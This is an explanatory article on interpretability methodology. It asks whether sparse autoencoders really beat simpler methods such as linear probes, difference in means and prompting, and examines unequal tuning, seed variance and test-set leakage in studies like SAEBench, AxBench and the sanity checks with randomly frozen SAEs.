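# Unequal tuning and random-seed variance in comparisons between sparse autoencoders and simpler methods

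## How a sparse autoencoder is compared with a simpler method

Suppose a sparse autoencoder (SAE) scores 0.85 on a benchmark and a simpler method scores 0.83. An SAE is a wide network with one hidden layer that researchers train on a language model's internal activity, in the hope of splitting that activity into parts a person can name. The simpler method, such as a logistic regression on the same activity, takes much less compute. Interpretability researchers, who study what goes on inside neural networks, have published many such comparisons, some with the SAE ahead and some with it behind.

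A gap of two hundredths may not be meaningful. Judging it requires knowing how many settings the researchers tried for each method and on which data, whether method A would reach 0.85 again if retrained, and how many test items the scores are based on. The claim may also go beyond the score. It is easy to move from "the SAE did well" to "the SAE found these concepts in the model", but the second statement needs different evidence.

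### What a sparse autoencoder computes

A language model turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a vector of numbers at every layer, and these vectors are its activations. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, the vector has 768 entries. A single entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, so an SAE re-describes the vector $x$ as a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a suite of benchmarks for SAEs, write the standard form as

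$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D h + b_D,$$

and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|h\|_1 .$$

The left-hand equation is the encoder and the right-hand one is the decoder. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $h$ is one latent, with its own row of $W_E$ and column of $W_D$. The latent activates when $x$ points far enough along its row, and the decoder then adds its column to the reconstruction, scaled by the latent's activation. The columns of $W_D$ together form the dictionary. A feature is the property of the input, or the direction in activation space, that a researcher takes a latent to represent.

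An SAE's width is its number of latents, and its L0 is the average number of latents active on one input. Karvonen and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents and targeted L0 values from 20 to 640. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024), Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues trained a much larger SAE, with 16 million latents, on GPT-4.

The second term of the loss is meant to keep L0 low. A count of active latents has no gradient that an optimiser can use, so the loss uses the L1 norm, the sum of the activations, instead. This penalty also makes activations too small, an effect called shrinkage. For example, suppose a single latent has a decoder vector of length one and a correct activation of $a$. Minimising $(a-h)^2 + \lambda h$ over $h$ gives $h = a - \lambda/2$, so the activation is too small by $\lambda/2$, or zero if $a$ is less than $\lambda/2$.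 In a real SAE the latents overlap and the formula is no longer exact, but the penalty still pulls activations towards zero. In addition, $\lambda$ controls L0 only indirectly, so someone who wants 50 active latents has to train with several values of $\lambda$ and check the resulting L0.

Gao and colleagues avoid both problems with an activation function called TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest latents on each input and sets the rest to zero. The loss is then reconstruction error alone, and L0 equals $k$ by construction. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) names two drawbacks of TopK. It uses the same $k$ for simple and complicated inputs, and some latents die, meaning that they stop activating. Gao and colleagues count a latent as dead after 10 million tokens without activating. Large SAEs with the L1 penalty also have dead latents. Other designs include JumpReLU, where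 each latent learns its own threshold, so the choice of design is itself a setting.

### The simpler methods

Most comparisons use one of two tasks. In detection, a method has to tell whether a text shows some concept, such as being in French. In steering, it has to get the model to write text that shows the concept.

Logistic regression on raw activations, often called a linear probe, learns one weight per activation entry from labelled examples and outputs a probability. Difference in means subtracts the average activation of the negative examples from that of the positive ones and uses the resulting vector,

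$$w = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h ,$$

where $H^+$ and $H^-$ are the two sets of activations. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions along which activations vary most. Random directions replace the learned vectors with random ones, to show how much of a score comes for free. Prompting simply asks the model, in words, to do the thing.

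Given a direction $w$, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for detection and steering, scores detection by the dot product of the activation with $w$ and steers by adding $\alpha w$ to the activation, where $\alpha$ is the strength. An SAE can also supply the direction, since any column of its decoder can serve as $w$.

These names can refer to different methods, and PCA is the most ambiguous. Wu and colleagues use the first component of the positive examples as a steering direction. Karvonen and colleagues fit PCA to 200 million activations and treat every component as a latent. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses PCA to compress activations before a logistic regression. A claim that an SAE beat PCA could refer to any of these. Random baselines differ too. One control SAE in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin,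 2026) has random weights but a threshold tuned so that about as many latents fire as in the trained SAE, which is a stricter comparison than random weights alone.

### Settings and the tuning budget

Whoever trains the SAE must choose its width, its L0, the layer of the language model and the number of training tokens, as well as ordinary optimiser settings such as the learning rate. Karvonen and colleagues train on 500 million tokens. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varies the number from 5 million to 500 million.

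To use a trained SAE for detection or steering, a researcher has to choose which of its thousands of latents to use. For detection, Kantamneni and colleagues run the labelled training texts through the encoder, rank latents by the absolute difference between their average activation on positive and on negative examples, keep the top $k$ (16 or 128 in most of their experiments) and fit a logistic regression on those. For steering, a language model usually reads texts that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description, or label, and the researcher looks for a label that matches the concept. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, instead select and label latents with a supervised pipeline. The selection method can therefore be tuned too, and it can use labelled data just as a probe does.

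The baselines also have settings to tune, but fewer. Logistic regression needs a regularisation strength, which keeps it from fitting noise in the training examples. Kantamneni and colleagues try ten values between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{5}$, and for PCA regression they search between 1 and 100 components. Every probe also needs a choice of layer. Steering with any direction needs a strength, because too little has no effect and too much ruins the text. Prompts can also be worded in different ways.

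A method's tuning budget is the number of configurations tried and the compute, labelled data and researcher effort used to choose its settings. A comparison has a tuning asymmetry when one method received a larger budget than the other. An asymmetry can be hard to establish because the parts of the budget can't be converted into one another. An SAE is trained once on hundreds of millions of unlabelled tokens and can then be used for any number of concepts, whereas the supervised methods in AxBench need labelled examples for every concept (Wu and colleagues give them 144). Many studies download their SAEs, for example from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models. Other people have already tuned these SAEs, but the researchers who download them can choose only among the available widths, layers and L0 values.

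### Training, validation and test data

To avoid fooling themselves, researchers usually divide the labelled data into three parts. They fit the weights on the training split. They then choose between settings by scoring each fitted candidate on the validation split, which contains examples not used for fitting. The paper reports the score on the test split, which should not be used to make any decisions.

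The best of several noisy scores is too high on average. Suppose ten settings all have a true accuracy of 0.84 and are scored on a test split of 1,000 items. Each measured accuracy then has a standard deviation of about 0.012 from chance alone. If the ten errors were independent, the best score would average about 0.858, which overstates the true accuracy by nearly 0.02, the whole gap in the opening example. Settings scored on the same items tend to have correlated errors, so the real bias is usually smaller, but it is always upward and grows with the number of settings tried. The winner's validation score is inflated in the same way, which is why a separate test split is needed.

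With more than 128 labelled examples, Kantamneni and colleagues hold out a fifth for validation. With fewer, they use cross-validation, in which each portion of the data takes a turn as the validation split, and with three or fewer they have to choose on the training examples themselves. Wu and colleagues sample ten instructions per concept, pick the steering strength on half of them and report the score on the other half. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge a slight leakage in their work, because they picked which SAEs to use, and the value of $k$, by looking at test scores averaged over many datasets. A validation split also helps only as far as it resembles the test split. When they deliberately corrupt training labels, the validation labels are corrupt too, so they stop using validation to choose between methods and instead compare one fixed SAE probe with logistic regression.

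### Where randomness enters

Even with clean splits, the reported score is one draw from a distribution. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, write the whole procedure as

$$\mathcal{P}(S) = \mathrm{Opt}\big(S, \mathrm{HOpt}(S)\big),$$

where $S$ is the data available for fitting and validation, HOpt searches for good settings and Opt trains the final model with them. Both steps involve chance. Training depends on initial weights and on the order of examples, and the search depends on which settings it happens to visit and how it splits the data. Ideally, they argue, anyone claiming that A outperforms B would repeat all of it, search included, which hardly anyone can afford.

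It helps to distinguish several sources of random variation in SAEs. The training seed is the random number that fixes the initial weights, and in some studies it fixes more. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), one seed sets both the initial weights and the text samples used for training and evaluation, while *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) changes only the initial weights. Trying two seeds therefore means different experiments in different papers. Data order is a separate source of variation when the seed doesn't affect it. Karvonen and colleagues hold it constant by training all their SAEs on the same tokens in the same order.

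An evaluation reseed repeats the benchmark on the same SAE with new randomness in the test procedure. Chanin does this five times per benchmark. In one benchmark, a language model describes each of 1,000 randomly drawn latents, and a second language model predicts from the description where the latent will fire. Chanin repeats this benchmark both with new latents at every reseed and with the same 1,000 throughout, to separate variation due to the choice of latents from variation due to the language models. The amount of evaluation noise varies greatly between benchmarks.

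Measured accuracy also varies because the number of test items is finite. Bouthillier and colleagues model this with a binomial distribution, in which a classifier with true accuracy $p$, tested on $n$ independent items, has a measured accuracy with standard deviation $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For an accuracy of 0.85, the standard deviation is 0.011 on 1,000 items and 0.036 on 100. The datasets are also a sample. The original probing benchmark in SAEBench uses five, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113, and a method that wins on average over five datasets might not win on a different five.

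Test items and datasets affect every method, but the training seed affects only some. Difference in means is arithmetic, so the same data always give the same vector. PCA has a closed-form solution, which is unique up to sign unless eigenvalues are tied. Logistic regression has no closed form, but its loss is convex (bowl-shaped) and, with the usual L2 regularisation, has exactly one minimum. The optimiser therefore reaches the same solution from any starting point, to within its stopping tolerance.

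The loss of an SAE is not convex. If two latents of an SAE trained to a minimum are swapped, encoder rows and decoder columns together, the SAE still computes the same function, so the new parameters are an equally good minimum. If the loss were convex, the midpoint between the two sets of parameters would have to be at least as good. But at the midpoint both latents are the same average of the original pair, and the reconstruction is generally worse. The order of the latents doesn't matter in itself, but because the loss is not convex, training from two starting points may lead to solutions that differ in more than the order of their latents.

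Some of the simpler methods also depend on the random seed. Kantamneni and colleagues include among their baselines a small neural network, which depends on its initial weights, and random directions are determined entirely by the seed.

### Claims about performance and claims about features

How much the training seed matters depends on the claim. Other training runs have no bearing on the claim that a particular published SAE scores 0.85. But the claim that SAEs score 0.85 on a task is about a training procedure, so it concerns the average score over all the runs that procedure could have produced. A single run gives an estimate of that average but doesn't show how far off the estimate might be. Both claims are about performance, and both can be true even if every run reaches its score with different latents.

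A feature claim is about the latents themselves: that a certain latent represents deception, say, or that the dictionary lists the concepts the model uses. Here a different set of latents at the next seed is a problem however steady the score is, and Paulo and Belrose report that seeds do change the set. Ghosh and colleagues draw the same line between functional behaviour and the reproducibility of features. To compare two dictionaries they scale every decoder vector to length one and compute

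$$d_D = \min_{P} \|\bar{D} - \bar{D}'P\|_F ,$$

where $P$ runs over all reorderings of the latents and the Frobenius norm adds up the squared differences and takes the root. The distance is zero only when both dictionaries contain the same directions.

An SAE trained on all the data and one trained on a random fraction of it provably approach the same features as the data grow, if four conditions hold. The two runs must share an objective, the measured loss must converge to the true loss, training must approach the minimum, and every minimum must contain the same features up to reordering. More data helps with the second condition but not the fourth, and the third is not guaranteed when the loss is non-convex.

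Claims about features can also be tested one latent at a time. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a feature similar to a given one reappears in an independently trained SAE. A researcher who wants to name a particular latent needs this probability, which the benchmark score does not provide.

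## The case that well-tuned simple methods remove the sparse autoencoder's advantage

Critics of SAEs often argue that their published wins over simpler methods came from weak baselines. They say the researchers in these comparisons had usually set up the simpler method badly, and that more work on it would have shrunk or removed the SAE's lead.

For detection tasks, there is good reason to expect well-tuned simple methods to remove the SAE's advantage. An SAE computes its latents from the activations, so the latents can't hold information about the text that the activations lack, and they usually hold less because reconstruction is imperfect. A probe on the latents can win only if the SAE has put the information into a form that lets a classifier learn from fewer examples or with less risk of overfitting. That could happen, but better regularisation or a better way of combining tokens might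 give a probe on raw activations the same benefit.

The early SAE papers don't settle whether well-tuned simple methods can match SAEs, because they mostly addressed a different question. In 2023, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic and, separately, Cunningham and colleagues studied whether latents are easier to interpret than the alternatives. Bricken and colleagues compared latents mainly with single neurons. Cunningham and colleagues also compared them with random directions, PCA and independent component analysis, a related method that finds statistically independent directions. A neuron or a random direction has no settings and PCA has hardly any, so there was little to tune. Neither paper's argument depended on beating a classifier trained for a particular task.

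Kantamneni and colleagues found only a few studies in which sparse autoencoders helped on a practical task. Each study examined a single example in detail, and their baselines varied in rigour.

### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues tested SAEs against strong competing methods on 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a piece of code is in Python or whether a headline ran on the front page. They trained classifiers on Gemma-2-9B's layer 20 activations at the last token of each text. They repeated the core experiments on Llama-3.1-8B with SAEs from the public Llama Scope collection.

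The score is the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect classifier gets 1.

Five kinds of classifier use the raw activations: logistic regression, PCA followed by logistic regression, k-nearest neighbours (which classifies by the labels of the most similar training examples), XGBoost (a large collection of decision trees) and a small neural network. Each gets ten hyperparameter settings. The six SAE probes all use logistic regression with an L1 penalty, applied to the top 16 or the top 128 latents of each of three SAEs.

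The "quiver of arrows" procedure imitates a practitioner who must commit to a method before seeing any test data. For each dataset it goes as follows:

1. Train every baseline and keep, for each, the setting with the highest validation AUC.
2. Pick the baseline with the highest validation AUC and record its test AUC.
3. Add the SAE probes to the pool, pick again by validation AUC, and record the test AUC of the new pick.
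4. Subtract the first test AUC from the second.

If $P$ is the set of baselines and $P'$ is the same set with the SAE probes added, each dataset contributes

$$\Delta = \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P'} - \mathrm{AUC}^{\text{test}}_{P},$$

and the average of $\Delta$ over datasets is the benefit of having SAE probes available.

The benefit can be negative. Suppose logistic regression has a validation AUC of 0.90 and a test AUC of 0.89, while an SAE probe has 0.91 and 0.87. A practitioner with access to SAEs picks the SAE probe for its higher validation score and loses 0.02 in test AUC. If a baseline has the highest validation score, the practitioner picks it with or without access to SAEs, and $\Delta$ is zero.

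In standard conditions, with balanced classes and up to 1,024 training examples, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets. Adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered the average test AUC, and the fall comes entirely from those 14 datasets because results on the other 99 didn't change. This is decent evidence that adding SAE probes doesn't help. However, the small fall doesn't show that SAE probes come close to the baselines on a typical dataset, since the procedure didn't use them on most datasets.

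### Scarce, unbalanced, mislabelled and shifted data

Kantamneni and colleagues hoped that a short list of meaningful SAE latents would help where a classifier on thousands of raw activation entries has trouble learning. They had not expected SAEs to outperform simpler methods with plenty of clean data, so they made the data worse in four ways.

The scarcity tests used 20 training-set sizes between 2 and 1,024 examples. The imbalance tests varied the share of positive examples from 5% to 95% in 19 steps. Neither showed a meaningful average gain from SAE probes at any setting. SAE probes were chosen on as many as 40 datasets, but choosing them didn't improve results on the test data.

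For label noise, they flipped up to half of the training labels. They compared logistic regression with a fixed SAE probe that used 128 latents from the 16,000-latent SAE, and the SAE probe did worse on average. On Llama, too, SAE probes brought no average improvement in any of these conditions, although they did clearly better on a few datasets.

The fourth condition was covariate shift, where the test texts differ in kind from the training texts. The researchers used eight such datasets, each with 300 shifted test examples. They changed the language in some, and in others they altered the spelling of names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. A fixed SAE probe often generalised worse than logistic regression.

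In one of these failures, a latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English, with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the texts were translated into French. When GPT-4o translated the phrase itself into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and didn't respond to the French one at all. Its label was "mentions of living rooms or parlors", but it detected something narrower than that.

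### Early wins that did not last

Subhash and Josh, the study's two lead authors, describe in their post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* how promising SAE results kept disappearing once they worked harder on the baseline. For example, SAE probes seemed to be ahead on some noisy datasets, but they had been taking the maximum over test scores. When they chose by validation score instead, they could not reliably tell in advance whether the SAE probe or the baseline would be better.

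In 2024, Bricken and colleagues reported that SAE probes using more than one token slightly outperformed baselines on one dataset about biological weapons. They used max-pooling for both methods, taking the highest value of each SAE latent and each raw activation entry anywhere in the text. This was probably unfair to the baseline. A latent has a meaning of its own, so its maximum shows whether the concept occurred somewhere in the text, but a single activation entry usually has no such meaning. Kantamneni and colleagues confirmed that max-pooling raw activations works poorly.

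They tried max-pooled SAE probes themselves. Against baselines that saw only the last token, SAE probes had won on 2.2% of datasets, and with pooling they won on 19.6%. Then the researchers built a baseline that could also use the whole text, with the output

$$\sum_t \mathrm{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v),$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$. Training fits two vectors: $v$ scores each token, and $q$ determines how much weight the token gets. With this baseline in the pool, the SAE win rate fell to 8.7%.

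The percentages represent very few datasets. Kantamneni and colleagues describe a random sample of 60, but their table of results lists 46, and 2.2%, 19.6% and 8.7% correspond to 1, 9 and 4 of those 46. The last step removed five of the nine wins, but it both improved the baseline and let each side choose between pooled and last-token probes by validation score. This supports the suspicion about the earlier result but doesn't prove it, because Kantamneni and colleagues did not have the earlier dataset.

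SAEs also seemed to have an edge in finding faults in datasets. In one dataset of texts labelled as written by a person or by ChatGPT, a single latent separated the two classes with an AUC of 0.82 while firing mostly on full stops and other punctuation. This worked because the AI texts tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. But when the team ran the baseline logistic regression classifier over more than 2.5 million tokens of general text, it also responded most strongly to punctuation, so the baseline could have revealed the same fault.

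The other dataset was CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One SAE latent, with a test AUC of 0.76, fired on ungrammatical sentences, including many labelled "grammatical". When three language models voted on 1,000 sentences, the result differed from the label for 25% of them. Logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences, but the SAE still seems to have some advantage on this dataset. On the sentences where the vote differed from the label, the single latent did better than the 128-latent SAE probe, which did considerably better than logistic regression.

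That comparison needs some care because the original labels on those sentences are wrong by construction, so a classifier scores well by failing to reproduce the labels it was trained on. All three classifiers had about the same accuracy over the full set of corrected labels, so the latent must have made extra errors on the correctly labelled sentences that offset its gain on the mislabelled ones. It may still be the better tool for finding bad labels, but not for classifying grammar.

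Subhash and Josh still regard this kind of work as the best current case for SAEs. Existing SAE tools made the faults much easier to find than the baseline did. They also doubt that the baseline would reveal a spurious cue that was only the second or third most useful for the task.

Other researchers have seen SAEs' advantage shrink in the same way. Sam Marks co-authored one of the best-known positive results, which used SAE latents to remove gender bias from a classifier of people's professions. Deleting gendered words also worked well on that task. Marks accepts that the task was easier than it had seemed and that the result is now weaker evidence for SAEs.

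### Which side the design favours

Kantamneni and colleagues criticize other studies for weak baselines, so their own study should treat sparse autoencoders and baselines equally. But they made several choices that could bias the result.

| Choice | Side it favours | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20 for every Gemma task | Baselines | The baselines did best there on average |
| Five kinds of classifier on activations, one on latents | Baselines | A neural network or XGBoost might have done better on latents too |
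| At most 128 latents per probe | Baselines | On almost all datasets AUC kept rising with more latents, in a test that went up to 512 |
| SAEs and number of latents narrowed down by average test AUC | SAEs | The choice used scores from data that should have stayed unseen |
| Six SAE probes in the pool | Probably baselines | One of them may win on validation by luck and then do worse on the test |
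| Ties on validation go to the SAE probe | Unclear | SAE probes get picked more often, but not necessarily when they are better |
| One released training run per SAE | Neither in particular | Another run might do better or worse |

The tie rule matters mostly when data are scarce. With few examples, several methods often tie with perfect validation scores, and the rule then picks an SAE probe. This preference can still count against SAEs if the chosen probe does worse on the test data than the methods it tied with.

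Readers of the post objected most to the choice of layer. How easily a concept can be read from a few latents may vary by layer. A dense probe can compensate for a poorly chosen layer by combining many entries that are weakly related to the concept, but a probe limited to a few latents can't. One commenter proposed running every method at a range of layers and using validation to choose among them. The reply was that this probably wouldn't make a big difference, but that using a single layer does favour probes somewhat. This remains a guess because the study reports SAE probes on Gemma-2-9B only at layer 20.

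Narrowing the set of SAEs by test AUC, by contrast, probably gave SAEs a small advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues first tried all the available SAEs at layer 20 and found that width hardly mattered while a larger L0 helped. They then kept the SAE with the largest L0 at each of three widths. They relied on averages over many datasets, which limited overfitting to any one test set.

The two sides had about the same number of settings to choose from. Five baselines with ten settings each make 50 candidates, and six SAE probes with ten settings each make 60. However, the baseline candidates were more varied, which probably helps more than ten extra settings of the same kind.

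The use of released SAEs is harder to judge. Averaging over 113 datasets reduces the noise from the datasets but not from SAE training, because the same few SAEs are used on all of them. If one of those SAEs came from a poor training run, that affected every comparison that used it.

Kantamneni and colleagues also compared the best SAE probe directly with the best baseline on test AUC, and the SAE probe scored lower in every condition, so the quiver procedure isn't responsible for the negative result. They tested SAEs of eight designs, trained on the smaller Gemma-2-2B, and newer designs performed only slightly better, by a margin too small to be statistically significant.

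Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge that more work on SAE probes could still reverse the result. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) reported SAE probes that beat baselines on safety-related datasets after pooling over tokens, converting each latent to an on-off value and using all the latents. But their baselines used only a single token, the same weakness that had already inflated the SAE win rate once. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried on-off latents in their own pooled setup, the results got worse.

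### Google DeepMind's negative result

At about the same time, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran into the same problem on a task they had chosen themselves. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in requests to a chat model, including requests with a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get the model to comply when it should refuse. They trained on 4,046 examples and tested on 3,850 from different sources, some with jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

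Linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect, even on the new kinds of request. A single SAE latent could not fit even the training data. About 20 latents fit it and did well on similar test data, but they did clearly worse than the linear probes on the new kinds of request. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse there, which suggests that the reconstruction had lost information the task needed.

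In this study the SAEs got more of the tuning effort. After the first disappointing results, the team retrained SAEs on chat data, fine-tuned existing ones and tried reinitialising some of their latents. Fine-tuning closed only about half the gap. The linear probes did benefit unfairly from the researchers' use of SAEs to find and remove spurious formatting differences between harmful and harmless examples. Without that cleaning, the probes might have relied on those differences. Smith and colleagues mention this, but think they could have found the differences by other means given more time.

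The team decided to give basic SAE research a lower priority, citing other negative results as well, among them the steering comparison in AxBench.

Marks doubts that we can learn much about SAEs in particular from such experiments. Even an SAE that split activations perfectly into understandable concepts might not produce better sparse probes, because a classifier that depends on only a few concepts won't necessarily generalise better. A commenter on the post by Subhash and Josh adds that some tasks may combine many elementary features, so any short list of latents would omit most of them. A member of the DeepMind team replied to Marks that a small deficit would have been acceptable, but that a large one means that the SAE missed the right concept or that harmful intent is not a single concept for the model.

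Marks would consider it a fairer test if a person chose which latents a classifier may use, based on what the latents mean. Kantamneni and colleagues tried a small version of this with a language model in place of the person. The model ranked eight latents by relevance, and the researchers dropped the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the AUC on two of three shifted tasks, by 0.024 and 0.052, but the shift had lowered it by much more. It didn't help on the third task. Three tasks are too few to settle the question, but the results show no sign of a large hidden advantage for sparse autoencoders.

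### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Classification is only one use of SAEs, and a defender could say that their real strength lies in interpretability or in editing a model's behaviour. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, test those as well, with baselines made from the SAE itself. They keep part of the SAE at or near its random starting values and train the rest:

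- In the frozen decoder variant, the decoder vectors stay at their random starting values, while the encoder learns.
- In the frozen encoder variant, the encoder vectors stay random, while the activation thresholds and the decoder learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder variant, each decoder vector may move, but its cosine similarity with its starting value has to stay at 0.8 or more.

If the usual metrics measure how well an SAE has learned the model's features, a fully trained SAE should beat all three easily.

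The SAEs are otherwise trained identically, on 500 million tokens in the same order and with the same hyperparameters. In the main experiments, each has 73,728 latents and is trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. The table gives results for a BatchTopK SAE, a version of TopK that keeps the largest activations across a batch of inputs, with an L0 of 160. Explained variance is the share of the variation in activations that the reconstruction captures. Probing uses the single best latent for each concept. Causal editing tests whether changing latents can alter one fact in the model's output, such as which country Paris is in, without affecting other facts. The ranges are standard deviations over three seeds.

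| Variant | Explained variance | Probing accuracy | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 ± 0.001 | 0.721 ± 0.026 | 0.720 ± 0.049 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 ± 0.001 | 0.659 ± 0.035 | 0.728 ± 0.038 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 ± 0.004 | 0.692 ± 0.014 | 0.554 ± 0.028 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 ± 0.004 | 0.638 ± 0.013 | 0.641 ± 0.027 |

The researchers measured interpretability on 200 latents, using the same kind of describe-and-predict test that Chanin repeated. The fully trained SAE scored 0.90 and the soft-frozen one scored 0.88, in a single run each. The comparisons across L0 values also come from one seed.

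Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines "match" fully trained SAEs, citing scores of 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. The baseline probing score comes from the frozen decoder, which does badly at editing, while the editing score comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which does badly at probing. For each variant, the researchers also report the better of two ways to draw the random vectors. The baselines therefore had several attempts at each metric and the full SAE had one, an inequality in tuning that favours the baselines. However, the frozen variants had to use the full SAE's hyperparameters, which may not suit them.

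The paper's own significance tests also suggest that "match" is too strong. Across two SAE designs and three model-layer combinations, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for causal editing. With three seeds per variant, a test can easily miss a real difference, so the remaining comparisons don't establish that the methods are equal.

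It is also unclear how random the baselines are. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given feature direction has practically no chance of lying within the permitted range of any soft-frozen decoder vector. This is right for exact alignment, but a unit vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting value can have a learned component of length $\sqrt{1-0.8^2} = 0.6$ in any direction perpendicular to that starting value. Two random vectors in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so 0.6 leaves a lot of room for learning. They also tried stricter limits. At 0.95, which caps the learned component at 0.31, probing fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681.

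Both decoder variants also have a fully trained encoder. The encoder determines when a latent fires, and the interpretability and probing scores depend on exactly that. Good scores there show that an SAE can have useful detectors without meaningful decoder vectors, which is a real problem for anyone who reads features off the decoder. They don't show that random detectors work as well as learned ones. The frozen encoder is the test of that, and it does worse: its probing accuracy is 0.638, and only about 30% of its latents reach an interpretability score above 0.7. (Chanin's control SAE, with random weights throughout, is stricter still.)

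The causal editing score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing would score around 0.5. On layer 19 of Gemma and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B, all the SAEs score between 0.48 and 0.54, so their similar scores there may only mean that none of the edits had much effect.

Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing how people evaluate SAEs, not rejecting SAEs themselves. To test the objection that latents might be meaningful in groups even if single ones are not, they trained probes on the five best latents for each concept. The fully trained SAE led the best frozen variant by 3.0% to 7.9%, which they consider marginal. But in five of the six combinations of SAE design, model and layer, the lead was larger with five latents than with one.

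## The case that sparse autoencoders were the less tuned side

Defenders of SAEs argue that critics tend to take an off-the-shelf SAE, pick a latent by its automatic label, and compare it with methods that had training data for the task. The main dispute of this kind is about steering on AxBench, whose results were among those that led the Google DeepMind team to give SAE research a lower priority.

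### How AxBench scores steering

Wu and colleagues test steering at two layers in each of two models, the instruction-following versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, with 500 concepts per layer. The model has to follow instructions from Alpaca-Eval, a public set of requests for chat models, while working a concept into each answer. In one example, it has to explain natural selection with "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences".

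GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, acts as the judge. It gives each answer a 0, 1 or 2 for whether the concept is present ($c$), whether the answer relates to the instruction ($i$) and whether the text is fluent ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$s = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f},$$

which is zero if any of the three ratings is zero. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. The lowest score above zero is 1, so a method that averages 0.165 must have got zero on at least five answers in six.

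| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
| SAE | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
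| SAE-A | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.128 | 0.104 | 0.107 | 0.083 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

Prompting puts a prompt about the concept, written by a language model, in front of the instruction. LoRA and LoReFT are forms of fine-tuning that use little compute and make small additions to the model's weights and activations, respectively. ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues introduced, learns one direction per concept from labelled examples. SAE-A is an SAE with a different way of choosing latents.

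The SAE did worse than difference in means in every comparison, but only by 0.018 at layer 31 of the larger model. It did better than two other simple methods, PCA and the linear probe.

### How much tuning each method received

The 500 concepts are labels of SAE latents. Wu and colleagues took them from Neuronpedia, a website with automatic labels for the Gemma Scope latents, most of them written by GPT-3.5-turbo or GPT-4o-mini. To steer towards a concept, they used the latent that came with the label. This helped the SAE because every concept had a latent. But if a label was wrong, they steered with the wrong latent. Some labels are also strange things to steer towards, such as "Statements about the nature and condition of entities".

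Even an accurate label can mislead about steering, because it describes the texts that make a latent fire, while steering depends on what the latent's decoder vector makes the model write. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two for 215 latents with reliable descriptions of both, and found different meanings for 70.7% of them. For example, one latent fires on tourism and makes the model more likely to write "Malibu" or "Puglia". Many of these differences are mild, and a judge looking for tourism might well accept "Malibu".

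Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain at least part of the SAE's low score. They tried to fix this with SAE-A, which ignores the labels and picks the latent that best separates the positive from the negative training examples. SAE-A did slightly worse at steering than the plain SAE. They also tried clamping, which sets a latent's activation to a fixed value instead of adding its decoder vector to the model's activations. Clamping averaged 0.088, compared with 0.165 for addition. So they did make some effort to improve the SAE's results, although on Gemma-2-2B they had to use SAEs trained on the base model because nobody had released any for the instruction-following version.

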